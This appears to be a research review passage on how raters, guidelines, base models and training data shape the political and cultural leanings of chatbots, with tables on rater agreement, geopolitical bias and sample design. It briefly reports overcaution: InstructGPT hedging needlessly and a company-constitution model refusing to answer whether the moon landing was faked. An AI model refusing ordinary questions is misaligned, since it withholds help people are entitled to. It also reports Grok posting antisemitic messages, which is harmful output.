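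Models can also express different political views when they vote on specific proposals than when they answer general questions. Barmettler gave eight leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. The same models that had agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire now mostly agreed with parties of the centre and centre-right. The format may explain part of this shift, because the questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only yes or no. Grok voted yes only three times and rejected both progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like caution than ideology. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 47 of the 48 votes, but its training data may have included many of the results.

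### Developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved from questionnaires to testing how their models handle political requests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative, and looked for five problems, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models* reports that OpenAI found bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses. That figure probably includes responses on every subject, which would make it a poor measure of bias in political conversations. In its summary, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI acknowledges moderate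 bias on emotionally charged prompts.

Anthropic tests a model's even-handedness by giving it two opposite requests and checking whether it puts the same effort into both. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that the law weakens it. Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

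Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these answers, including its own. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders differed most on Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded neutral but did not do what the user asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on what the grader counts as even-handed.

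These tests are closer to ordinary use than a survey is, but they measure something different. A model can argue both sides of every dispute equally well and still pick the liberal answer whenever it has to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's test and leaned towards Democrats on Törnberg and Schimmel's. Neither result identifies the people whose preferences shaped the model.

### Resembling a group does not mean its members rated the data

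These results do not establish that liberal graduates rated the answers. Santurkar and colleagues note that the tuned models they tested resemble groups that were common among InstructGPT's surveyed raters, such as people with degrees. But they warn that this resemblance does not show who the raters were, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the workforce behind its commercial models.

Most of the raters who answered the InstructGPT survey were not American, but OpinionQA can compare a model only with Americans. If a model had learned its opinions entirely from raters in Manila and Dhaka, its closest match on the test would still be an American group. Because the traits also overlap, a model that resembles graduates will probably resemble Democrats and people with high incomes to some extent, even if its raters were neither.

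Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions Anthropic's early model matched. The model's answers resembled American opinion and its human raters were mostly North American, but the resemblance could come from the base model, the example answers or the developer's instructions rather than from the raters.

In Ryan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rather than human raters judged the answers used in preference training for three of the four chat models. These three models still moved towards American opinion. GPT-4 had learned from human feedback, so some raters' preferences may have reached the models through it, but comparing the models' answers with a survey can't identify those raters.

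## Is it the raters, their instructions or the base model that sets a model's values?

A model's opinions could come from its raters, their guidelines, the base model, or the example answers and other post-training data. Good evidence shows that each has some effect, but most studies change only one of them, so they don't show which matters most. The most important source also seems to depend on the subject. For example, some base models already lean one way on policy questions, while preferences between rival countries mostly appear after post-training.

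### How OpenAI screened its raters

Besides writing InstructGPT's guidelines, OpenAI's researchers chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Ouyang and colleagues list four criteria in the screening test:

- how often an applicant agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive, a label that covered toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political material
- how often the applicant's rankings of answers matched the researchers' rankings
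- how well the applicant answered sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups the applicant felt able to judge sensitive speech about

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively.

A test like this can change the make-up of a pool even if nobody intends it to. Suppose half the applicants come from a group whose members typically agree with the researchers on 78% of items, and half from a group whose members typically agree on 72%. On a 100-item test with a pass mark of 75%, about 80% of the first group would pass, compared with 29% of the second. The first group would then make up nearly three-quarters of the pool.

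OpenAI's screening may have made little difference on ordinary prompts. The company also hired raters who had not taken the screening test and did not train on their work. These raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and they agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters (77% compared with 73%). Ouyang and colleagues also divided the screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 69.6% of the excluded group's choices, compared with 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups.

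These results suggest that the raters shared many tastes, but they are little evidence of whether the raters agreed on divisive questions. GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked, so raters with very different values could agree that InstructGPT was better. The unscreened raters probably also worked from the same guidelines, which may explain some of the agreement.

### How far can guidelines override raters' own views?

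When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this kind of hedging arose partly because they told raters to reward humility about what the model knows. They did not test this by changing the instructions.

Changing the guidelines can also reverse the same rater's choice. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. A rater who followed these instructions could have chosen a useful but risky answer over a cautious but less useful one for training, then made the opposite choice for evaluation.

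Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest experiment on guidelines, reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which raters give their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, under which every rater applies the same prescribed view. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often raters agreed, as a percentage and as Fleiss' kappa, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

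| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People asked to apply criteria but given only a short definition disagreed as much as people giving their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Those given the short definition apparently filled its gaps with their own views. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so the make-up of the pool should matter much less in the cases they cover.

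The experiment used yes-or-no labels for short posts, and the researchers did not train a model on the results. Guidelines for comparing chatbot answers have to cover far more situations, so they will have more gaps. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse group of raters even when the guidelines prescribe one view. Whether a developer should prescribe a view depends on how it will use the ratings.

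A guideline can change a model even if raters don't follow it very often. In the first worked example, 66% of the pool's choices went to answer A. Suppose the guidelines favour B, and raters follow them in three judgments out of ten but otherwise choose as before. Support for A then falls to about 46%, as it would if the developer instead cut the first group's share of the pool from 70% to 45%. With that example's training settings, the trained model would give A about 18% of the time instead of 99.9%.

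Guidelines can also have unintended effects. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or other test items after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and so did about 61% of the items that workers then wrote. In one set of questions about the duration of events, all the examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. For two of the datasets, the researchers also compared items written with and without examples. The patterns were much less common without the examples, which is good evidence that the examples had encouraged them.

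These shared patterns can't explain the differences that Geva and colleagues had found between workers' writing. But they can make a whole pool's work look alike, and a researcher might mistake this similarity for a taste the workers already shared. The effect is probably weaker when people choose between finished answers than when they write their own text, and InstructGPT's raters did both.

### xAI's instructions to its tutors

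Press reports suggest that xAI has used guidelines to steer Grok's politics. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* (February 2025) drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It reported that xAI used a training document to tell its raters, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, citing the same investigation, adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

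According to Business Insider, xAI's document defined wokeness partly as being attentive to "important societal facts and issues". This broad definition leaves much to the tutors' judgment. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, people given only a short definition relied on their own views, so a conservative tutor and a liberal one could apply xAI's instruction very differently.

The reports show what xAI wanted from its tutors, but not how much their work changed Grok, and the tests of Grok's politics described earlier were inconclusive. Grok's behaviour may also change for reasons unrelated to tutors. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions that Grok itself receives, and Grok then posted antisemitic messages, some praising Adolf Hitler. The US fact-checking site PolitiFact concludes that both Grok's training, including how xAI tells it to respond, and the material it draws on probably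 contributed.

### When developers leave the judgment to raters

Raters' own values can influence a model most when the guidelines are short. Those in Anthropic's early project were short and largely let workers decide what was helpful or harmful. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic also did not assess these workers mainly on agreement about which answer was better, so someone with an unusual idea of harm was less likely to lose the work than under a test like OpenAI's.

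Even so, Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The researchers think this explains why their models became somewhat more honest. If they are right, even a brief instruction to raters can have a visible effect on a model.

OpenAI first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. It instead asked more specific questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group. The ratings then depend less on each rater's values and more on whoever decides which kinds of harm to ask about.

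Raters can influence the model when the judgment is left to them, but we can't tell from this how much they do. The earlier experiments, which tune a model on one group's ratings at a time, are better evidence of their influence.

### What reward models keep from the model they start from

Reward models built on Llama and Gemma have different leanings even after training on identical preference data. In one example from Christian and colleagues, the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. A reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while one the same developer built on Llama scored versions of "freedom" highest.

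To test whether preference data removes this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. In a run with about 77,000, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed at first, then stopped about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of the difference. Even then, a gap remained between each of these models and a third one built on Alibaba's Qwen.

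InstructGPT's dataset contained more comparisons than this. Its raters ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives at least 198,000 comparisons before removing ties. But comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they probably contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons. The training experiments also did not test other values, which may need different amounts of data.

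These experiments started with versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained as assistants, so some of the difference could have come from those companies' raters or guidelines. However, Christian and colleagues found a similar split in the word probabilities of the base models, so at least part of the difference seems to have existed before any human rating.

The effect on a finished chatbot is less clear. A preference for "freedom" over "love" as a one-word answer is not a political position, and a chatbot's longer answers depend on many other things. But the experiments show that the same raters, guidelines and comparisons can still produce reward models with different leanings.

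### Do base models already have political opinions?

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of models' politics in their training data. They sampled the data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The data used to train base models contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

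OLMo 3 was the only model whose later-stage training data had also been published. Less of this data was political, but the political part leaned further left, with a left-to-right ratio of 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

The researchers then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They used many wordings and repeated each one 30 times, because base models often give inconsistent answers. Most of the base models already took recognisable positions, such as supporting more environmental protection. In OLMo 3, these positions kept the same direction throughout post-training and changed only in strength. Pythia had no statistically significant position on four of the eight policy areas.

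Models' positions across the eight areas closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This fits the idea that models pick up opinions from text, but the four datasets used to train the base models were so similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish cause. To do that, researchers would have to change the political balance of the data and retrain the model.

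Even if the base model sets the direction of a model's values, training on raters' choices may still affect their strength. OLMo 3 does not show whether this happened, because the study did not compare different raters.

### Geopolitical bias before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026) reach a different conclusion about international disputes in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each model read short accounts of a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and judged which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably, to separate real preferences from habits such as picking the first option.

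During post-training, all three Western models moved against China, while three of the four Chinese models moved in its favour. In the table, 0 is neutral, a positive score favours China, and a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

| Chinese model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
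| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen is by far the strongest case. Its base version was close to neutral, even though Alibaba had trained it largely on Chinese text. Its chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Telling the model to be as neutral as possible weakened this preference but did not remove it. The preference also extended to invented countries, with Qwen favouring Zhaodong over Bretherland.

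The overall pattern is less certain. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move in the same direction relative to their developers about one time in eight. The pattern was statistically significant in a test that also included the size of the changes. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. When it could explain its reasoning first, it chose China about as often as the other country, though its underlying probabilities still favoured China, much less strongly. Models also did not always favour their developers' countries. France's Mistral leaned against France when the questions were in English and towards it only when they were in French.

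Calling six base models "near-neutral" is also generous. The lowest score among them was −0.73, which means odds of about two to one against China. The researchers left out GLM's base version because it behaved so differently from the others that it may already have had some assistant training. Base models are also hard to test with multiple-choice questions. Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either permitted answer in English, so its score is weak evidence of its preferences. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have biases their test did not detect.

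Despite the title, the study can't show that "the humans" were responsible. It compares models before and after all of post-training, which includes example answers, preference data and safety training. A change could have come from raters, from guidelines they applied against their own views, or from answers written by another AI model. Bladon and Bent say they can't identify which part of post-training matters, or whether developers intended the result. To find out, researchers would need versions of each model saved after every stage, and information about who or what produced the data.

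This study's findings can be reconciled with those of Ceron and colleagues. A base model can learn a fairly consistent view of environmental policy from its training text without consistently taking one country's side in imaginary conflicts. The two studies also tested different models. Neither should therefore be used as evidence that all of a model's values come from the same stage.

### A political lean without political ratings

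Some reward models lean left even when nobody has rated political answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, first tested three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics.

The researchers then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four datasets, which covered subjects such as science and basic facts about the world. They removed the political material they found, which was about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. Of the 12 resulting models, 11 still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Larger models usually leaned further left.

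This is a reason not to blame liberal raters for every liberal-leaning model, because the truthfulness data recorded whether statements were correct, rather than which political answers people liked. But the cause is still unclear. Fulay and colleagues checked whether simple wording patterns could explain the lean, and found that they might for one dataset but not for the other three. The models may instead have started with a lean. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a collection of text in which Ceron and colleagues found about 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

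The lean may also have arisen because some left-leaning statements were closer to established facts, particularly on subjects such as climate change. It varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model favoured right-leaning statements on taxes, and those trained for truthfulness also favoured them on the death penalty. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the 13,855 pairs of political statements, so it may have made one side's arguments sound more accurate or agreeable. Having supporters of each side write their own statements would help test this.

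### When a model does the rating

Developers can also replace some human raters with a model that follows written principles, often called a constitution. Anthropic introduced this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), starting with a model already trained on human ratings of helpfulness. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers using the principles, and rewrote them, and Anthropic used the rewritten answers for training. An AI model then compared pairs of answers using the principles, and these comparisons replaced human judgments of harmlessness in the preference data.

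With a written constitution, a crowdworker's own idea of harm no longer directly decides which answer is less harmful. The people who write the constitution, whether company staff or members of the public, gain influence, and at least part of the standard is set out in a document that outsiders can read and criticise.

But a rater still has to interpret the principles. If a constitution requires the less harmful answer but has no rule for weighing offence against censorship, the AI rater has to use its own judgement, much as the people given a short definition of hate speech did. It will rely on what it learned from its training text and any earlier human feedback. Developers could estimate how much the rater's interpretation matters by giving several AI raters the same constitution and answers and counting how often their choices differ.

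Earlier raters can therefore influence a model without judging any of its answers. In Anthropic's method, human ratings of helpfulness had already shaped the model that wrote and revised the answers. An AI rater that has also learned from people's choices can pass on their preferences when it compares answers. This may have happened with GPT-4's judgments in Ryan and colleagues' study.

Each round of training can also make a preference stronger. In an earlier example, 55% of human raters preferred answer A, and the model trained on their ratings gave A about 88% of the time. If this model then compares answers for a second model and picks A just as often, 88% of the comparisons used to train the second model will favor A. After the same kind of training, the second model would almost never give B, although 45% of the original raters preferred it.

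This would not always happen. A model may judge answers differently from how it writes them, and a clear rule in the constitution could override its preferences. But if the minority view does disappear from the AI's comparisons, surveying human raters won't reveal the problem, and collecting more comparisons from the same AI won't fix it.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varied raters, guidelines and base models together. Röttger and colleagues changed the guidelines, Christian and colleagues changed the starting model, and the US–German study changed whose ratings several models learned from. A crossed experiment, which tries every combination, could compare the effects directly:

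1. Recruit two rater pools that differ on one trait, such as politics, and are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Randomly give half of each pool guidelines that ask for their own views, and the other half detailed guidelines that prescribe an answer. Show everyone the same prompts and candidate answers.
3. Teach two base models to act as assistants using the same example answers, then train each of them on each of the four resulting preference datasets.

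This produces eight models. The table shows how often each would give answer A rather than B to an invented question, as predicted by the formula for ideal training with β = 0.1. In pool X, 55% of raters prefer A, compared with 45% in pool Y. The detailed guidelines favour B, and raters follow them in one judgment out of five. One starting model favours neither answer, and the other gives A 80% of the time.

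| Raters and guidelines | Starting model favours neither answer | Starting model gives A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pool X, own views | 88% | 97% |
| Pool Y, own views | 12% | 35% |
| Pool X, detailed guidelines | 8% | 26% |
| Pool Y, detailed guidelines | 0.3% | 1% |

With the neutral starting model, replacing pool X with pool Y lowers the figure from 88% to 12%. Keeping pool X but introducing the detailed guidelines lowers it to 8%. Changing both at once would produce a large difference but would not show how much was due to each. The effect of the starting model also depends on the ratings. When raters use their own views, changing the starting model adds 9 percentage points for pool X and 23 for pool Y.

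A real experiment would need several more controls. The US–German study lacked two of them, which are models trained on random halves of the same pool and members of both pools to judge the finished models. If researchers use a separate reward model, they should vary its starting model independently of the chatbot's, because Christian and colleagues' results suggest that each starting model could add its own leanings. They should also include both ordinary and divisive requests, since the main cause may differ between them.

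The human ratings need not be very expensive. By the earlier formula for small pools, 400 people making ten comparisons each on the same issue would give a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points, small compared with the ten-point gap between the pools. Four such groups would make 16,000 comparisons, which would cost $16,000 per issue at a dollar each, though a human comparison often costs more.

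Developers could also learn from their ordinary rating work if raters recorded which guideline they relied on for each judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters don't usually do this and proposes that they should. If two pools differed mainly on items where no guideline applied, the raters' own views would be a likely cause. If they cited the same guideline but chose differently, the guideline would probably need to be clearer. These records would be imperfect, because a rater might choose an answer first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

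## How can a representative or diverse rater pool be recruited?

A developer that wants its ratings to reflect a particular population needs to choose how to recruit raters instead of relying on whoever a labelling company supplies. It can draw people at random, fill quotas, take a set number from each group or let anyone join. The method determines what the developer can claim about the ratings.

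### Random samples, quotas, equal groups and open calls

In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so researchers can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. No other design supports as strong a claim, although the claim weakens if many people refuse to take part. For its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), the United Nations' development agency, UNDP, mostly dialled random phone numbers and interviewed about 1,000 people each in countries such as Tunisia, South Africa and Türkiye. In Germany and the United States, where fewer people now agree to phone surveys, it also used web panels whose members are recruited at random.

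A phone call works for a short questionnaire but not for comparing four long chatbot answers, so a random sample of raters would need something like those web panels. Hadfield and Konya (2026) point out in *The Global Representativeness Index* that nobody can draw a simple random sample of the whole world, because no complete list of its people exists.

Quotas are cheaper. A recruiter accepts people until the pool has the right number of women, of people over 55, and so on. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes groups of 200 to 300 Americans recruited through Prolific to match the census. A quota sample can be expected to match the population only on the traits that have quotas. It may still contain too many graduates and liberals, as the comparisons of Prolific with national surveys showed.

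A stratified sample with equal groups is best for finding out whether groups differ, but its unweighted average doesn't represent any real population. An open call, such as OpenAssistant's, can bring in objections the developers hadn't thought of. It can't show how common those objections are, because participants select themselves.

### What does it cost to hear from a small group?

If a group makes up 2% of a country, a proportional sample of 1,000 people contains only 20 of its members. If half of those 20 prefer answer A, the margin of error is 22 percentage points, so the true share among the whole group could easily be from 28% to 72%. A developer that wanted 200 members of the group in a proportional sample would need 10,000 raters.

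The alternative is oversampling, which means recruiting more of the group than its share of the population. To describe the whole country, the developer then has to give those extra raters less weight, which makes the overall result less precise. Hadfield and Konya use a standard formula for this loss:

effective sample size = N / (q₁²/p₁ + q₂²/p₂ + …)

N is the sample size, q₁ is the first group's share of the population, p₁ is its share of the sample, and so on for the other groups. The table applies the formula to 1,000 randomly chosen raters, assuming opinion is evenly divided.

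| Members of the 2% group | Everyone else | Margin of error for the group | Effective sample for the country | Margin of error for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | ±22 points | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 200 | 800 | ±6.9 points | 832 | ±3.4 points |
| 500 | 500 | ±4.4 points | 520 | ±4.3 points |

Recruiting 200 members of the group makes the group's result three times as precise and barely affects the national result. Recruiting equal numbers from each group, however, loses almost half the sample's value for national estimates.

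Having too few people from a group shrinks the effective sample more than having too many. If a group makes up 20% of the country but only 2% of the pool, the effective sample falls to 377, because a few people have to stand in for a fifth of the population. The table's second row has the same 18-percentage-point mismatch in the other direction, and the effective sample is 832. A developer that is unsure of a group's size should therefore recruit slightly too many of its members.

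The formula leaves out the cost of finding people. A recruiter who contacts people at random has to reach about 10,000 to find 200 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. Platforms such as Prolific avoid this by asking participants about themselves in advance, so a developer can invite people from that group directly.

### Diverse raters need diverse answers

Even a perfectly recruited pool of raters can express only the preferences that the candidate answers allow. The best evidence comes from Meta's paper on the Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

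Meta's researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match each country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked a favourite from four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

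Most of the requests measured people's values on one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as individual freedom and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant scale and averaged each person's scores.

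People's preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. The researchers suspect the countries were similar because the requests were not political. For everyday requests, recruiting a wider range of people within each country may therefore add more variety than recruiting from more countries.

The researchers then had 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer the same requests in English, and used GPT-4o to score the answers. Almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of the people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both scales.

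The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, so it measures which values people favoured when they picked one of the other three. It therefore doesn't show that the other 59% dislike what models write. GPT-4o's scoring matched the researchers' own labels only 80–91% of the time. But the models' answers were clearly much more alike than people's preferences.

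This similarity is a problem for preference datasets, because developers usually get candidate answers by running one or more models several times. When Meta's researchers did this, on average only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one with survival values. Suppose a user is struggling with a loss, and a religious rater would like a reply that draws on faith. If all four answers are secular, adding more religious raters would not help.

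### Asking one model for different answers

To fix this, the researchers asked the model once to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" instead of running it four times. The model could then make each answer different from the others in the set. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

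To test whether this affects training, the researchers compared three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's opening messages. One set came from running Llama 3.3 70B repeatedly, another was PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third came from asking Llama for deliberately different answers. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as traditional values. The researchers then trained models on these choices and checked whether their answers expressed that value more than the original models' answers did.

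Models trained with either of the ordinary sets won about half of these comparisons, no better than chance, while those trained with the deliberately different answers won about 70–90%. The simulated rater had the same preferences every time, so the difference must have come from the candidate answers. Asking one model for varied answers was also much more useful than using 21 models without asking for variety.

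The researchers acknowledge that they tested this benefit on only two scales of values. The method also depends on which views the model's answers represent. If the answers omit or caricature a particular minority's view, raters who hold that view still have no good answer to choose.

### Who rated the answers in Community Alignment?

Meta then used this method to build the dataset. A rater's first message received three deliberately different answers and one default answer, and in later turns all four answers were deliberately different. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

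The 3,603 people who made these comparisons were not the YouGov participants. A labelling company recruited them for $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Meta gave the company targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the pool missed many of them:

- In India, 69% of raters were men and 74% were under 35.
- Many people over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed live help by video call.
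- Every rater needed some English, because the instructions were in English and Meta's contractor had to check the written explanations. This probably excluded many people with less schooling.
- In the United States, only 8% of raters had no education beyond secondary school.

Meta ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups, then chose a subset of raters in each country that roughly matched its targets for age, gender and ethnicity. The subsets contain 2,215 people in total and leave out 39% of the raters. Meta gave up on balancing education and warns against treating the subsets as fully representative.

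Balancing a subset of the American raters by age, gender and ethnicity did not balance it politically. Among all the American raters, 33% placed themselves on the political left and 17% on the right. In the balanced subset, the figures were 34% and 15%, a slightly wider gap.

### Recruiting equal numbers from combined groups

Balancing each trait separately can leave gaps, so Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, set a target for each combination of traits. For DIVE, their dataset on AI-generated images, they used Prolific to recruit 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. After removing careless raters, they had 637 people.

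Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images, with the prompts that produced them, and rated how harmful each image was to them personally and how harmful others would find it. The researchers paid each person $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average. With at least 690 participants, the ratings cost at least $15,500 before any platform fees.

A randomly chosen woman's rating of personal harm was higher than a randomly chosen man's about 55% of the time. For Black raters compared with White raters, the figure was 57%. The gap between the youngest and oldest generations was statistically significant but tiny, at 50.3%. All three gaps were smaller when people judged how harmful others would find an image.

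Rastogi and colleagues also simulated ordinary safety checks, in which about five people rate each image and their average decides the label. They compared five raters from one group with five from everyone else. Of the 450 images that involved bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 as unsafe that the others would probably have passed. Changing the pool would therefore have changed the label on about one in 18 of these images. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose images that earlier raters disagreed about.

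Raters who shared more than one trait, such as race and age, sometimes agreed with one another more than raters who shared only one. Raters from Gen Z, the youngest generation, agreed with one another only slightly more than with outsiders, while Black Gen Z raters agreed with one another much more than with outsiders. But most of these results were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groups they had tested.

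The design is also limited because each image has only about 32 ratings spread over 30 groups, or roughly one per group, even though the total number of ratings is large. DIVE can show that young Black women tend to rate a certain kind of image differently, but it may include only one young Black woman's rating of any single image.

Trained safety specialists and two automatic filters passed many images, especially biased ones, that DIVE's raters most often considered harmful. In DICES, the earlier chatbot dataset, experts instead flagged more than the crowd did, so experts are not consistently stricter or more lenient than the public. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the specialists' demographics, so they can't tell whether company policy or personal background caused the difference. They also did not retrain an image model on the ratings.

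### Letting the public write the rules

Developers can also ask the public for principles rather than ratings. In an experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the country on age, gender, income and region. They could not set a quota for race because their survey supplier did not track it. They also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a trial. The sample therefore represents, at best, Americans who had already heard of the technology.

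Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and requests that a constitution could not fulfil.

To choose the winning statements, software sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. If 86% of each group agreed, it scored 0.74, just above the cut-off of 0.723. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, it scored 0.48 and failed, even if a large majority of all participants supported it.

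*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large group that votes differently from the rest, but the objection holds for small minorities. Suppose everyone supports a statement except a religious minority that makes up 2% of participants. Even if they all belong to a voting group containing a third of the participants, 94% of that group still supports the statement, and it passes easily.

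Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one written by the company. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model at mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

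Training on the public's constitution did not change which side of American politics the model resembled more. On OpinionQA, the model was two to three points less similar to every ideological group than the other model was, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. One likely reason its political leaning did not change is that the scoring kept only statements with broad support, so the constitution contained little about the questions that divide liberals from conservatives, which are also the questions where the make-up of a pool matters most. Both models also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness.

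### OpenAI's test of its own rulebook

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI used ratings to check rules it had already written. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. As in Meta's dataset, OpenAI made three of the answers deliberately different and took the fourth from an existing model, GPT-4o.

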